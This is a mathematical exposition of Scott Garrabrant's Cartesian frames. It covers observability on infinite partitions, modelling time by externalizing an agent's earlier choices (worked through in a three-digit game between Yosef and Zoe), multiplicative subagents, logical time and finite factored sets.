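The eight definitions are equivalent only for finite partitions. Suppose the environment picks a natural number and the agent answers 0 or 1. A world is a pair of number and answer, so each row is an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, one for each number. Let the agent's options be the eventually constant sequences, which give the same answer from some point on. The agent can then give any answers to a finite list of numbers, but must give the same answer to all the others.

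This agent observes each individual number. To follow a₀ if the number is 7 and a₁ otherwise, it uses the sequence a₁ with the answer for 7 replaced by the one from a₀. Changing one answer leaves the sequence eventually constant, so the new sequence is also one of the agent's options. If observing a partition means observing each of its parts, the agent observes the partition that puts every number in its own part.

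But the conditional policies definition requires the agent to be able to follow any set of instructions, such as "answer 0 if the number is even and 1 if it is odd". Following these instructions produces a sequence that alternates forever, so the agent does not have it, and the two definitions disagree. The proof that they agree for finite partitions builds a policy one branch at a time, and with infinitely many branches it never finishes. The assuming definition also fails here, since the product of its pieces contains every sequence of 0s and 1s.

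The agent can observe whether the number belongs to a given set only if that set is finite or leaves out finitely many numbers. It therefore cannot observe whether the number is even, although the set of even numbers is an infinite union of observable sets. Observables are closed under finite unions, but not always under infinite ones.

The agent can observe every part and still not tell odd from even, so this is too weak to count as observing the number. But requiring the agent to have every policy may be too strong. Suppose its options are all the sequences that a computer program can produce. It can then observe any set whose membership a program can decide, including the even numbers. But there are more infinite sequences than programs, so the agent lacks some policies and, under this requirement, does not observe the number.

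One of Garrabrant's proposals is to require only a restricted class of policies, such as continuous functions or Kakutani functions, which can return a range of responses instead of one. He hopes this would let the theory include games in which each player chooses a probabilistic strategy while knowing the other's.

If policies in such a game were unrestricted, some pairs of policies would have no consistent outcome. Suppose two players each choose a probability of playing heads. The first player matches the second's probability, and the second chooses 1 if the first's probability is at most ½ and 0 otherwise. No pair of probabilities satisfies both policies, so there is no world to put in that cell of the table. If both policies are continuous, a consistent pair always exists, because composing them gives a continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself, which must leave some point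 unchanged.

Restricting the policies also requires a new definition, because an agent limited to continuous policies fails the standard test. For example, suppose a heater's output must vary continuously with the temperature, with both measured from 0 to 1. The heater cannot observe "the temperature is below ½", because the policy "full power if below ½, otherwise off" jumps at ½. The only observable sets of temperatures are the empty set and the whole scale.

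Garrabrant suggests that one might be able to construct such restricted classes from the idea of distinguishing two sets, but the heater example shows that his definition of distinguishing would need to change first. Intuitively, the heater can distinguish temperatures below ⅓ from those above ⅔, since it can run at full power when cold, turn off when hot and reduce its power gradually in between. But the intermediate power levels violate the definition, which requires every output to match either "full power" or "off". Without this condition, the heater would satisfy the definition, but so would the agent that avoids both sets. One possible repair is to replace the condition with a requirement that no column contain worlds from both sets.

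### Choosing a definition

The standard definition is the best default for a finite partition and a fixed level of detail, because the facts it counts as observable can be freely combined. The alternatives are useful when the standard definition gives the wrong answer for an identifiable reason.

| Definition | What the agent needs | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard observation of S** | A row that copies a₀ in S and a₁ outside it, for every a₀ and a₁ | The fact is settled independently of the agent, and every world falls clearly inside or outside S |
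| **Distinguishing S from T** | A row that copies a₀ in S, a₁ in T, and either one elsewhere | A sensor is reliable only in some cases, or the agent can avoid both S and T |
| **Observing at a coarser level** | The standard rows, after dropping some details from the worlds | Looking or thinking leaves a trace that does not matter to the question |
| **Observing S after externalizing S** | The standard rows within each group of options that agree about S | The fact is partly the agent's own decision, and the agent has further choices that could depend on it |
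| **Observing every part of an infinite partition** | The standard rows for each part separately | The agent only needs to recognise individual answers or finite sets of them |
| **Every policy on an infinite partition** | A row for every assignment of options to parts | The agent has no limits on how it can respond |
| **A restricted class of policies** | A row for every policy in the class, such as every continuous one | The agent's responses have a known limit, or two agents respond to each other |

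## Building a sequence of times for an agent

One row of a Cartesian frame can cover years of behaviour. Suppose two players each choose whether to cooperate, and cooperating means pressing a button every day for five years. The definitions so far treat "press the button every day" as a single option that the agent chooses all at once. Under the standard definition, a fact is observable only if everything the agent does can depend on it, including what it does before learning the fact. A fact that the agent learns halfway through is therefore not observable.

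The last post in Garrabrant's series, *Time in Cartesian Frames* (2020), deals with this by externalizing the agent's earlier choices, which means assigning them to the environment. A later agent then has its own frame, and one can work out what it controls and observes in the usual way.

### A digit that only the second choice can use

In Garrabrant's example, two players build a three-digit binary number. Yosef picks the first digit, Zoe picks the second, and Yosef picks the third. The worlds are the eight numbers from 000 to 111. From Yosef's side, the frame is:

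| Yosef's option | Zoe picks 0 | Zoe picks 1 | Zoe copies the first digit | Zoe reverses the first digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0, then 0** | 000 | 010 | 000 | 010 |
| **0, then 1** | 001 | 011 | 001 | 011 |
| **0, then copy Zoe** | 000 | 011 | 000 | 011 |
| **0, then reverse Zoe** | 001 | 010 | 001 | 010 |
| **1, then 0** | 100 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| **1, then 1** | 101 | 111 | 111 | 101 |
| **1, then copy Zoe** | 100 | 111 | 111 | 100 |
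| **1, then reverse Zoe** | 101 | 110 | 110 | 101 |

Zoe can respond to the first digit, so she has four columns. Yosef has two choices of first digit and four ways of responding to Zoe, which makes eight rows.

Yosef uses Zoe's digit, since two of his four responses depend on it, but "Zoe's digit is 0" is not observable in this frame. This fact corresponds to the set {000, 001, 100, 101}. The column in which Zoe copies the first digit contains 000 and 001, which are in the set, and 110 and 111, which are not. The column in which she reverses the first digit is also mixed.

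The mixed columns rule out policies such as "if Zoe's digit is 0, start with 1; otherwise, start with 0". Yosef can't follow this policy if Zoe copies the first digit, because her digit is then the same as the one he started with.

Even without the two responsive columns, the fact would not be observable. Zoe's digit would then pass the column test, but Yosef would still have only eight rows. He would need sixteen, one for each way of combining the four numbers in the first column with the four in the second. In each of the missing rows, the first digit depends on Zoe's. For example, one gives 000 if she picks 0 and 110 if she picks 1. To choose that row, Yosef would have to know her digit before she picked it.

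Yosef can therefore observe Zoe's digit for the purpose of choosing the third digit, but not for the purpose of choosing the first. The standard definition cannot express this because it treats both choices as a single choice.

### Handing over the first digit

Externalizing the partition of the worlds by first digit separates the two choices. The top four rows, which all start with 0, form one group, and the bottom four form the other. The environment now chooses the group, so Yosef must have chosen an option from each.

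This gives Yosef 4 × 4 = 16 options. The environment has 2 × 4 = 8 columns, one for each combination of a first digit and an option for Zoe, but they repeat in pairs. If the first digit is 0, for example, it makes no difference whether Zoe picks 0 or copies the first digit. Without duplicates, there are four columns, one for each possible pair of opening digits. These are the four rows in which Yosef copies Zoe after a first digit of 0:

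| After 0 / after 1 | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **copy Zoe / end in 0** | 000 | 011 | 100 | 110 |
| **copy Zoe / end in 1** | 000 | 011 | 101 | 111 |
| **copy Zoe / copy Zoe** | 000 | 011 | 100 | 111 |
| **copy Zoe / reverse Zoe** | 000 | 011 | 101 | 110 |

The other twelve rows follow the same pattern, with a different response after a first digit of 0. The sixteen rows cover every way of choosing a last digit for each of the four openings.

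Yosef loses a choice but ends up with twice as many options, because once the environment picks the first digit, he needs a plan for responding to Zoe in each case. In the original frame, each row fixes the first digit, so he needs only one plan. Adding a plan for the digit he doesn't pick would never affect the number and would only create duplicate rows. The number of rows is therefore a poor measure of an agent's power. Yosef has more options in the new frame, but each one narrows down the outcome less, since each new row contains four different worlds and each original row contains only two.

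Zoe's digit is now observable. It is 0 throughout columns 00 and 10, and 1 throughout columns 01 and 11, so no column is mixed. Each of these pairs of columns has four different segments, so Yosef needs sixteen different rows, and he has them.

Garrabrant turns this into a general definition. Let C be a frame over W, and let V and T be partitions of W. Then

V is observable in C after time T if V is observable in External_T(C).

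If T is the one-part partition {W}, all the agent's options belong to a single group and externalizing changes nothing, so observability after time {W} is ordinary observability. The only exception in what follows is an agent with no options, since externalizing gives it one. If T equals V, the definition becomes Garrabrant's weaker notion of observation, in which one externalizes a fact and then asks whether the agent observes it.

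For V to be observable after time T, all of the agent's remaining choices must be able to depend on V, but the agent need not have seen the answer to V by time T. When Yosef has picked the first digit and Zoe has yet to pick the second, her digit already counts as observable because his only remaining choice comes after hers. If he had to pick another digit before her turn, her digit would not be observable until one had externalized that choice too, since she could still respond to it.

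The later Yosef also observes the first digit, because he has a separate response for each group. This assumes that he remembers what he picked. Suppose that when he picks the last digit, he knows Zoe's digit but has forgotten his own. He can still settle on a first digit and a response to Zoe before the game starts, so his original frame has the same eight rows. Externalizing the first digit then gives him sixteen options, including one he could not carry out, "copy Zoe after 0 and reverse Zoe after 1". The original frame is the same whether or not Yosef remembers his first digit, so the definition treats him as remembering it in both cases.

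### Times as partitions

In the definition, the time T is a partition of W, which makes sense if each world is a complete history. Each moment then gives a partition, in which two histories are in the same part if they agree on everything up to that moment. Each part corresponds to what has happened so far, and the histories in it are the ways things could continue.

The three-digit game has four such partitions:

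- T₀ has a single part, W, because no digits have been picked.
- T₁ has two parts, one for each first digit.
- T₂ has four parts: {000, 001}, {010, 011}, {100, 101} and {110, 111}.
- T₃ has eight parts, each with a single number.

Each partition refines the one before, since two histories that agree on the first two digits must also agree on the first. In general, a sequence of times is a list of partitions T₀, …, Tₙ that begins with {W}, ends with the partition into single worlds, and becomes finer at each step, or at least no coarser. The agent at time Tᵢ is the agent of the frame

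Cᵢ = External_Tᵢ(C).

One constructs each Cᵢ directly from the original frame C. All the frames in the sequence are over the same set W, whose worlds are complete histories, and no world disappears as time passes. At T₂, for example, Yosef's frame still contains all eight numbers.

Working out each frame from the one before can give a different result from working it out directly from the original frame. Suppose Yosef picks all three digits alone, so his frame has eight rows and one column. Externalizing the first two digits directly sorts the rows into four groups of two. Yosef then has 2⁴ = 16 options, one for each way of choosing a last digit after each of 00, 01, 10 and 11.

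Now suppose one externalizes the first digit, and then externalizes the first two digits in the resulting frame. After the first step, each option specifies a second digit for each possible first digit. The second step moves both of these second digits to the environment. The sixteen options form four groups of four, so Yosef ends up with 4⁴ = 256 options. His last digit can now depend on what the second digit would have been if the first had been different, although that digit is not part of the history that occurs.

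The two frames are not biextensionally equivalent, even though Yosef controls and observes the same facts in both. In the game with Zoe, the shortcut happens to give the right frames, up to duplicates. Returning to the original frame each time avoids the problem.

### Later agents as members of a team

Yosef's later self is what Garrabrant calls a multiplicative subagent of Yosef as a whole. It has less power than the whole, but deleting some of Yosef's rows isn't enough to produce it. Garrabrant compares the two to a football player and the team. The player's teammates are part of the team, but from the player's point of view they are part of the environment.

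Formally, the agent of C is a multiplicative subagent of the agent of D if there are sets X, Y and Z and a function f from X × Y × Z to W such that

C ≃ (X, Y × Z, ⋄) and D ≃ (X × Y, Z, ∙),

where x⋄(y, z) = (x, y)∙z = f(x, y, z).

Here X contains the subagent's choices, Y contains the choices of the rest of the team, and Z contains the choices of everything outside the team. Each combination of choices leads to the same world in both frames. The only difference is that Y belongs to the environment in C and to the agent in D.

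For Yosef at time T₁, X contains the sixteen plans for the last digit, Y contains the two first digits, and Z contains Zoe's four options. If Yosef controls both X and Y, he has 16 × 2 = 32 rows. Each row of the original table appears four times, because he could have made any of four plans for the first digit he did not pick. Deleting the duplicates leaves the original eight rows.

Garrabrant proves that the same relationship holds between any two times in a sequence. Suppose U is a later partition that refines an earlier partition V. Externalizing V sorts the agent's original options into groups, and externalizing U divides these into smaller groups. Let

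- X be the set of all ways to pick one option from each small group,
- Y be the set of all ways to pick one small group from each large group, and
- Z be the set of all pairs (b, e) of a large group b and an original column e.

Then f(x, y, (b, e)) = x(y(b))·e. The environment first selects a large group b, then y narrows it to a small group y(b), and x picks an option from that small group.

Two checks complete the proof. If Y belongs to the environment, the column (y, (b, e)) has the same entries as the column for the small group y(b) in External_U(C). Every small group is y(b) for some y, so the two frames differ only in duplicate columns. If Y belongs to the agent, each pair (x, y) picks one option from every large group, as an option in External_V(C) does. Every option in External_V(C) arises this way, because y can pick the small groups that contain its chosen options and x can pick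 those options from them. The two frames therefore differ only in duplicate rows.

For each multiplicative subagent Cᵢ in this sequence, the agent makes every choice that remains after Tᵢ, not only the next one. In chess, for example, White's frame after the first move covers all of White's later moves. Yosef's example doesn't show this because he has only one choice left after the first digit.

Garrabrant thinks an agent that persists from a given time onward is the more natural notion, but he also shows how to recover single time slices. Since the later agent is one member of a team, another member, which he calls a "sister", must make the choices in between. He constructs the sister by leaving the choice of group to the agent and giving the choice within each group to the environment.

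Yosef's first slice has two options, 0 and 1. Its environment includes Zoe and Yosef's later self. With duplicates removed, the slice has sixteen columns, because each first digit can lead to any of four numbers, independently of the other. This slice controls only the first digit and observes only the two trivial facts, the empty set and W. The second slice, which covers Zoe's turn, has a single option. The third has the sixteen plans for the last digit.

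### What the agent loses and gains

As an agent moves through a sequence of times, the sets of worlds it can ensure, prevent or control never grow, and the sets it can observe never shrink. So if i ≤ j,

Ensure(Cᵢ) ⊇ Ensure(Cⱼ), Prevent(Cᵢ) ⊇ Prevent(Cⱼ), Ctrl(Cᵢ) ⊇ Ctrl(Cⱼ) and Obs(Cᵢ) ⊆ Obs(Cⱼ).

The first three results hold because the later agent is part of the earlier one. Suppose the later agent can ensure S. Then it has an option x₀ such that f(x₀, y, z) is in S for every y and z. The earlier agent also controls y, so it can choose x₀ together with any y₀, and the result will still be in S whatever z is. Some y₀ always exists because every large group contains at least one small group. The same argument applies to prevention, and the result for control follows from the other two.

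For observation, the proof again uses the fact that S is observable after externalizing V exactly when each large group passes the standard test on its own.

Suppose the large groups pass the test, and let a₀ and a₁ be any options in the same small group. Their large group contains an option a that matches a₀ where S holds and a₁ where it does not. We need to show that a is also in their small group. In each column, a gives the same world as either a₀ or a₁, and those two worlds are in the same part of U because a₀ and a₁ are in the same small group. So a gives a world in that part in every column, which puts it in their small group. Each small group therefore passes the test, so S is still observable.

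The three-digit game shows how large the changes can be. Its eight worlds have 2⁸ = 256 subsets. The table leaves out duplicate rows and columns.

| Digits externalized | Rows | Columns | Ensurable | Controllable | Observable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None (T₀)** | 8 | 4 | 207 | 162 | 2 |
| **First (T₁)** | 16 | 4 | 81 | 16 | 16 |
| **First and second (T₂)** | 16 | 4 | 81 | 16 | 16 |
| **All three (T₃)** | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 256 |

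There are always as many preventable sets as ensurable sets, because a set is preventable exactly when its complement is ensurable. The ensurable sets are easier to count if we group the worlds into four pairs by their first two digits: {000, 001}, {010, 011}, {100, 101} and {110, 111}.

At T₀, each row contains one world from each of the two pairs with a given first digit. A set is ensurable if it includes at least one world from each pair that starts with 0, or at least one from each pair that starts with 1. There are three ways to include at least one world from a pair, so 3 × 3 = 9 of the 16 possible selections from the worlds that start with 0 meet the first condition. Combining these with any selection from the other four worlds gives 9 × 16 = 144 sets. Similarly, 144 sets meet the second condition. The 9 × 9 = 81 sets that meet both conditions are counted twice, so the total is 144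 + 144 − 81 = 207.

Only four sets are neither ensurable nor preventable at T₀: the sets of worlds where Zoe's digit is 0, where it is 1, where it matches the first digit, and where it differs from the first digit. Each of the other 252 sets is ensurable, preventable or both. Since 207 sets are ensurable and 207 are preventable, 207 + 207 − 252 = 162 are both. Only the empty set and W are observable, because every other set contains some but not all of the worlds in at least one column.

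At T₁, each row contains one world from each of the four pairs. A set is ensurable if it includes at least one world from every pair, which gives 3⁴ = 81 sets. It is controllable if it includes exactly one world from every pair, which gives 2⁴ = 16. It is observable if it includes both worlds or neither from each pair, which also gives 2⁴ = 16. At T₃, every original row is in a group of its own. Yosef has one option left, which contains all eight worlds, so he can ensure only W, controls nothing and observes everything.

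Garrabrant describes time as "a sort of ritual" in which an agent gives up control in return for being able to condition on the world. The first digit fits this description well, since Yosef controls it at T₀ and observes it at T₁. He controls the last digit until T₂, and it becomes observable at T₃. The four facts about Zoe, which he could neither ensure nor prevent at the start, become observable at T₁.

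Between T₀ and T₁, however, Yosef loses 146 controllable sets and gains only 14 observable ones. At T₀, for example, he controls whether the number both starts and ends with 0. At T₁, the environment picks the first digit and Yosef picks the last, so he neither controls nor observes this fact. He observes it only at T₃. The rise from 16 observable sets to 256 is also a poor measure of what he learns, because at T₃ he has no choices left and, like the bystander with a single row, passes every test of observation automatically.

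### Why nothing changes when Zoe moves

The rows for T₁ and T₂ are identical because externalizing the first two digits groups Yosef's original options in the same way as externalizing the first digit alone. If two options start with the same digit, then in any given column Zoe sees that digit and responds in the same way, so both options lead to the same second digit. Externalizing the second digit as well therefore splits none of the groups, and C₁ and C₂ are the same frame.

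The later Yosef never had any influence over Zoe's digit, so he loses none when she picks it. He already had a response for each of her digits, so he gains no new ability to respond. A step in the sequence changes the agent's frame only if it divides one of the groups, which happens when the agent's remaining choices could affect which part of the new partition occurs.

In the sequence of frames, Yosef gains access to Zoe's digit when he gives up the first digit, not when she chooses hers. This differs from the usual picture of an agent, in which learning happens when a signal arrives. The partition T₂ records Zoe's move as part of the history, but Yosef's frame does not represent when he finds out about it.

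### Time as the elimination of worlds

Garrabrant's sequence is an updateless view of time, in which passing through time distinguishes worlds from one another but removes none of them. He contrasts it with an additive, updateful view, in which time is a nested sequence of subsets of W and each step eliminates the worlds that have not come about. If the number turns out to be 010, the additive sequence is

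W ⊇ {000, 001, 010, 011} ⊇ {010, 011} ⊇ {010}.

These sets are the parts of T₀, T₁, T₂ and T₃ that contain 010. The game needs eight additive sequences, one for each possible number, but a single sequence of partitions covers all eight.

One way to build the additive frames is to delete rows for Yosef's choices and columns for Zoe's. When Yosef picks 0, the four rows that start with 1 disappear. Removing duplicates then leaves four rows and two columns, in the same pattern as the sighted umbrella frame. When Zoe then picks 1, one column remains, containing 010 and 011.

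On this view, an agent can gain control as time passes. At the start, Yosef cannot ensure that the number is 010, because Zoe might pick 0. Once he has picked 0 and she has picked 1, he can ensure it or prevent it with his last digit. In the sequence of partitions, he never controls whether the number is 010. Even at T₂, his frame contains columns in which the first two digits are 00, 10 or 11, and no choice of last digit can make the number 010 in those columns.

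The additive view is closer to ordinary speech here. When a chess player's opponent blunders, people say that the player can now force a win, although no plan guaranteed one at the start of the game. The sequence of partitions does not directly capture this new power, because the player's later frame still includes games without the blunder. But one can recover it by assuming what has happened so far. In Yosef's frame at T₂, assuming that the first two digits are 01 deletes three of the four columns, and removing duplicate rows then gives the additive frame.

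The reverse is not possible from a single additive frame, because that frame no longer contains Yosef's plans for other openings. Garrabrant considers the updateless view better motivated, in line with his preference for updateless definitions of observation. In this game, the updateless view also keeps more information, and we can still determine what Yosef can do in the situation he has reached by adding an assumption.

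Garrabrant is less sure that a sequence of partitions is the right way to formalize time. In the comments on *Time in Cartesian Frames*, he calls it his favourite option for now and suggests another. One could list every pair of partitions U and V such that some subagent, perhaps a multiplicative one, can choose the answer to U while observing the answer to V. Coarsening either partition in a listed pair gives another pair on the list, so the interesting pairs are those in which neither partition can be made finer without making the other coarser. Garrabrant thinks the frontier formed by these pairs "looks a lot like time".

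In the three-digit game, Yosef as a whole can choose both the first and last digits while observing nothing. His later self can choose the last digit while observing the first two. It can no longer choose the first digit, because no agent in a frame with columns can both control and observe the same fact.

A reader asked whether "choose" in this proposal means that the agent can ensure each part of U or that it can control each part, then worked out that the two are equivalent when U has at least two parts. An agent that can ensure every part can prevent any one of them by ensuring another. The two meanings differ only when U is {W}, because any agent with an option can ensure W, but no agent can prevent W if its frame has a column.

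## What the choice of partitions decides about time

The modeller has to supply the partitions used to build a sequence of times. In the three-digit game they came from the story, in which Yosef picks a digit, then Zoe, then Yosef again. The calculation includes no check that the partitions match that story, and the proofs that control shrinks and observation grows require only that each partition refines the one before it. So it is unclear how much of the order comes from the table and how much from the modeller.

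### Handing over the last digit first

One way to find out is to run the game backwards by externalizing the last digit first. This groups Yosef's eight options by the last digit they produce in each of Zoe's four columns (she picks 0, picks 1, copies the first digit or reverses it).

| Last digits in the four columns | Options in the group |
|---|---|
| **0, 0, 0, 0** | "0, then 0" and "1, then 0" |
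| **1, 1, 1, 1** | "0, then 1" and "1, then 1" |
| **0, 1, 0, 1** | "0, then copy Zoe" |
| **1, 0, 1, 0** | "0, then reverse Zoe" |
| **0, 1, 1, 0** | "1, then copy Zoe" |
| **1, 0, 0, 1** | "1, then reverse Zoe" |

Only the first two groups leave Yosef a choice, so he has 2 × 2 = 4 options. The other four groups produce columns with the same number in every row, and together these columns contain all eight numbers, so every row contains every number. Yosef can therefore ensure only W and controls nothing, whereas he controlled 162 sets in the original frame.

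Yosef now has four observable sets instead of two, but he still does not observe Zoe's digit. In the columns from the first group, his choice of first digit can decide between 000 and 100, between 000 and 110, or between 010 and 100. No observable set can split a column, so each must contain all four of the numbers that end in 0 or none of them. The same holds for the four that end in 1. This leaves the empty set, W, the set of numbers that end in 0 and the set of numbers that end in 1. Yosef does observe the last digit, because he picks a first digit separately for each of the first two groups.

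The table below covers all six possible orders for handing over the digits. Each cell gives the number of controllable sets, then the number of observable sets.

| Order of handing over | None | One digit | Two digits | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First and second in either order, then last** | 162, 2 | 16, 16 | 16, 16 | 0, 256 |
| **First or second, then last, then the remaining digit** | 162, 2 | 16, 16 | 0, 256 | 0, 256 |
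| **Last, then the other two in either order** | 162, 2 | 0, 4 | 0, 256 | 0, 256 |

As partitions become finer, control never rises and observation never falls, whether or not the partitions follow the order of play. Garrabrant describes time as giving up control in exchange for being able to condition on the world. This description fits the backwards game too, so it can't be used to show that a given chain of partitions follows the order of play.

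A modeller might prefer the order that keeps control for longest, which is the top row of the table. This preference would rule out handing over the last digit early, but it would not settle whether Yosef's first digit or Zoe's digit comes first.

### Different partitions, the same frame

Those two orders give the same result because the partitions produce the same groups. Zoe's digit is 0, 1, 0, 1 across her four columns if Yosef starts with 0, and 0, 1, 1, 0 if he starts with 1. Grouping his options by Zoe's digit therefore separates those that start with 0 from those that start with 1, as grouping by the first digit does. Externalizing the first digit, the second digit or both gives the same frame. A modeller who wrongly believed that Zoe moved first would get the same sequence of frames as one who knew the rules.

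Many other partitions give this frame, such as the one for "do the first two digits match?". Any question about the first two digits gives the same frame if it has more than one possible answer. To see why, suppose such a question failed to separate options that start with 0 from options that start with 1. Zoe can reply to the two first digits independently, so both openings that start with 0 would need the same answer as both that start with 1. The question would then have only one answer. The four openings have fifteen partitions, and the fourteen with more than one part all work. No other partitions produce this grouping, because a partition that also depends on the last digit would split one of the groups.

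We therefore cannot tell from the later frame which time produced it. The original table contains the missing information, which we can see in the dual frame, where Zoe is the agent. She observes the first digit there, since each of Yosef's options fixes it and she has a separate reply to each value. She does not observe the last digit, because Yosef may copy her. The table thus records that Zoe's digit can depend on Yosef's first digit, but the sequence of Yosef's frames does not preserve this.

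### Looking for time among the subagents

In the comments on *Time in Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant proposes deriving time from a frontier instead of a chain of partitions. The frontier consists of the finest pairs of partitions (U, V) such that some subagent could choose the answer to U while observing the answer to V.

Merging some of the parts of U keeps the pair in the collection, as long as U still has at least two parts afterward. The reader who asked whether "choose" means "ensure" or "control" was worried that it might not, because the union of two controllable sets may not be controllable.

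The proposal does better than the sequence on the backwards game. Suppose a multiplicative subagent of Yosef (one member of the team that makes up Yosef) can force the first digit to be either 0 or 1, while the rest of Yosef is held fixed. Zoe's replies to 0 and 1 are independent, so across the columns each number that could result from forcing 0 appears alongside each number that could result from forcing 1. An observable set must therefore contain all of these numbers or none. The same reasoning applies to any other row the team can produce, and the team must be able to produce all eight of Yosef's original rows. These rows overlap enough that an observable set must contain all eight numbers or none, so the subagent observes only the empty set and W.

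Therefore, no multiplicative subagent can choose the first digit while observing the last. The frame in which Yosef hands over the last digit first contributes only pairs in which U is trivial and V is no finer than the last digit. These pairs are not on the frontier, because at the end of the game Yosef chooses nothing and observes everything. The pair in which he chooses the last digit while observing the first two is on the frontier.

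The modeller still has to decide, first, what to count as a subagent. Garrabrant put a question mark after the word "multiplicative". Suppose the modeller also counts a version of Yosef that has given up every option except "0, then 0" and "1, then 0". This version chooses the first digit and trivially observes the last, which is always 0. The collection would then include a pair that puts the last digit before the first.

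The frontier also contains more than one natural sequence. If Yosef observes nothing, U can have at most four parts, because each part must contain a whole row and each row has two numbers. After each first digit, Yosef can choose either the last digit or whether it matches Zoe's, so four partitions reach this limit. Some finest partitions correspond to no sensible question, such as {000, 010, 101}, {001, 011, 111} and {100, 110}. Someone would still have to pick out the partitions that represent moments in the game.

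Even then, Yosef's frontier alone would not show whether his first digit comes before Zoe's, since his later self observes both at once. To establish the order, one would need to combine his frontier with hers, where she chooses the second digit while observing the first.

### Coarser worlds and later times

An agent can also gain observations without any change of time. The AI that tests for primes does so when the modeller leaves its temperature out of the worlds. Externalizing cannot reproduce that coarse frame, because it never removes a world from the table. Every option belongs to some group, and the later agent can always pick that option for that group, so each world the option could produce is still in the table.

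Externalizing can still make primality observable for some partitions. One such partition has three parts: all the hot worlds, the cool worlds where the AI says "prime", and the cool worlds where it says "not prime". The four hot strategies form one group, and each cool strategy has a group to itself. The hot group passes the test because it contains every combination of right and wrong answers for the two kinds of number, and each cool group passes because it has only one option. Primality is therefore observable after the time this partition represents.

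The partition has a natural interpretation as the moment when the AI has decided whether to stay cool and, if so, what to say. Externalizing only the temperature is not enough, because the two cool strategies would then share a group that needs four rows to pass and has only two.

Coarsening and externalizing both gain the observation, but only coarsening preserves the AI's control over whether its answer is accurate. Coarsening leaves out details, which does not affect control over the facts that remain. In the externalized frame, some columns represent cases where the AI has already answered without thinking. Some of those answers are right and others wrong, and the later AI cannot change them.

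### An agent that sees a proof of its own action

A modeller may want an order of events that differs from clock time. Abram Demski's *Logical Time* describes a chess player who considers moving a bishop, imagines a line of play that ends in defeat, and leaves the bishop where it is. The imagined game never takes place, but the real game depends on it, so Demski places the real game later in "logical time". A simple model is a program that proves theorems in a fixed order, where each theorem's time is the point at which it is proved. Demski offers the idea as an aid to intuition and does not want a formal definition of it beyond formal accounts of logical cause and effect.

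Garrabrant hoped that Cartesian frames would help with "agent simulates predictor", a puzzle about logical time. In his version, an agent receives a proof that it will take a certain action, and then has to choose. Its choice helps determine whether it receives the proof. Garrabrant wants to say that deciding what to do on seeing a proof comes earlier than the proof, even though the agent reads the proof before it acts. The full proof would then not be a "true input" to the decision.

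A small frame captures part of this. Suppose the agent can go left or right and always receives a correct proof of what it will do. The frame has two rows and one column, which contains "proof of left, goes left" and "proof of right, goes right". The column is mixed, so the agent does not observe what the proof concludes. It cannot have the policy "do the opposite of what the proof concludes", because no world would result. Now suppose the environment decides whether the proof is on white or yellow paper. The agent can have a separate plan for each colour, so it observes the colour, which is therefore an input, unlike the conclusion.

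Externalizing the action puts the choice before the proof, as Garrabrant wants. The later agent observes the conclusion, but only because it has no choices left. The construction allows any chain of partitions, which is useful here but means that it cannot determine the right order by itself.

The proof also has to compress the agent's reasoning, which is the harder part of the puzzle. In the podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (AXRP), Garrabrant explains that an agent looking at a prediction of itself cannot simulate every step of its own computation, because the prediction is part of that computation. The prediction must therefore be less detailed than what the agent will do. MIRI's *Saving Time* (2021) applies this idea to decisions in general. An abstract model of the consequences comes before the choice, and the choice comes before the actual consequences.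 If the model and the consequences are treated as one event, the order appears to loop.

Garrabrant saw Cartesian frames as a step towards making inputs and outputs a matter of degree, which might allow an agent to take in some details of a proof but not others. The standard definition can separate the colour of the paper from the proof's conclusion, but under it an agent still either observes a given fact or doesn't.

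A frame can also require logically impossible worlds. If the agent's program always goes left, there is no correct proof that it goes right, yet the frame needs a world containing one. Garrabrant calls it a major open problem to extend the framework to logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the logical consequences of what one already knows.

### Deriving the order from factors

Garrabrant told AXRP that he had wanted to derive time from something more basic, and that he was unsatisfied with Cartesian frames because they still assumed too much of their own structure. His next theory, finite factored sets, describes a situation as a combination of independent factors. The history of a question is the smallest set of factors that determines its answer, and one question comes before another if its history is contained in the other's.

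In the three-digit game, the factors could be Yosef's first digit, Zoe's reply to each first digit, and Yosef's reply to each of hers. The first digit depends on one factor, Zoe's digit on three, and the last digit on all five. Each digit's history contains the previous digit's history, so the order of the digits follows without a chain of partitions. The modeller still has to supply the factors or infer them from data.

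*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) describes a model with two factors as effectively a Cartesian frame that doesn't specify which factor is the agent. Garrabrant thinks factored sets capture a meaningful notion of time, which Cartesian frames mostly fail to do.

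## Agents without fixed inputs and outputs

Researchers still use the kind of model that Garrabrant set out to replace, in which an agent and its environment exchange actions and observations. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), for example, begins with a finite set of actions and a finite set of observations. An agent is a function that takes the history of actions and observations so far and gives a probability for each next action, and an environment does the same for the next observation. If we leave out the probabilities, we can rewrite any such model as a frame and check whether the agent's observations are observable in Garrabrant's sense.

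### Translating actions and percepts

Suppose an agent receives one percept, 0 or 1, and then takes one action, 0 or 1. A world is a pair of percept and action. The agent has four policies and the environment can send either of two percepts, so the table is the same as the sighted umbrella frame except for its labels, and the agent observes the percept.

Now suppose the agent acts first and the environment then sends a percept that may depend on the action. The agent has two rows and the environment has four columns, as in the table for the person whose companion decides second, so the percept is not observable. The agent receives the percept but has no choice left that could depend on it.

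Longer exchanges mix the two cases. Suppose the order is percept, action, percept, action. For each value of the first percept, the agent chooses a first action and a response to each value of the second percept. That gives 2 × 4 = 8 plans for each value of the first percept, and 8 × 8 = 64 rows. The environment picks the first percept and a second percept for each possible first action, which gives 2 × 4 = 8 columns. The first percept is observable because the 64 rows contain every combination of plans for its two values, but the second is not, because it may copy the first action. The table below leaves out duplicate rows and columns.

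| Order of signals | Rows | Columns | Percepts the agent observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Percept, action** | 4 | 2 | The percept |
| **Action, percept** | 2 | 4 | None |
| **Action, percept, action** | 8 | 4 | None |
| **Percept, action, percept, action** | 64 | 8 | Only the first |

In the three-digit game (the third line) and in the longest exchange, externalizing the first action makes the later percept observable. An agent's observables in a given frame are therefore the facts it can take into account in all its choices in that frame. Many of the signals it receives are not observables.

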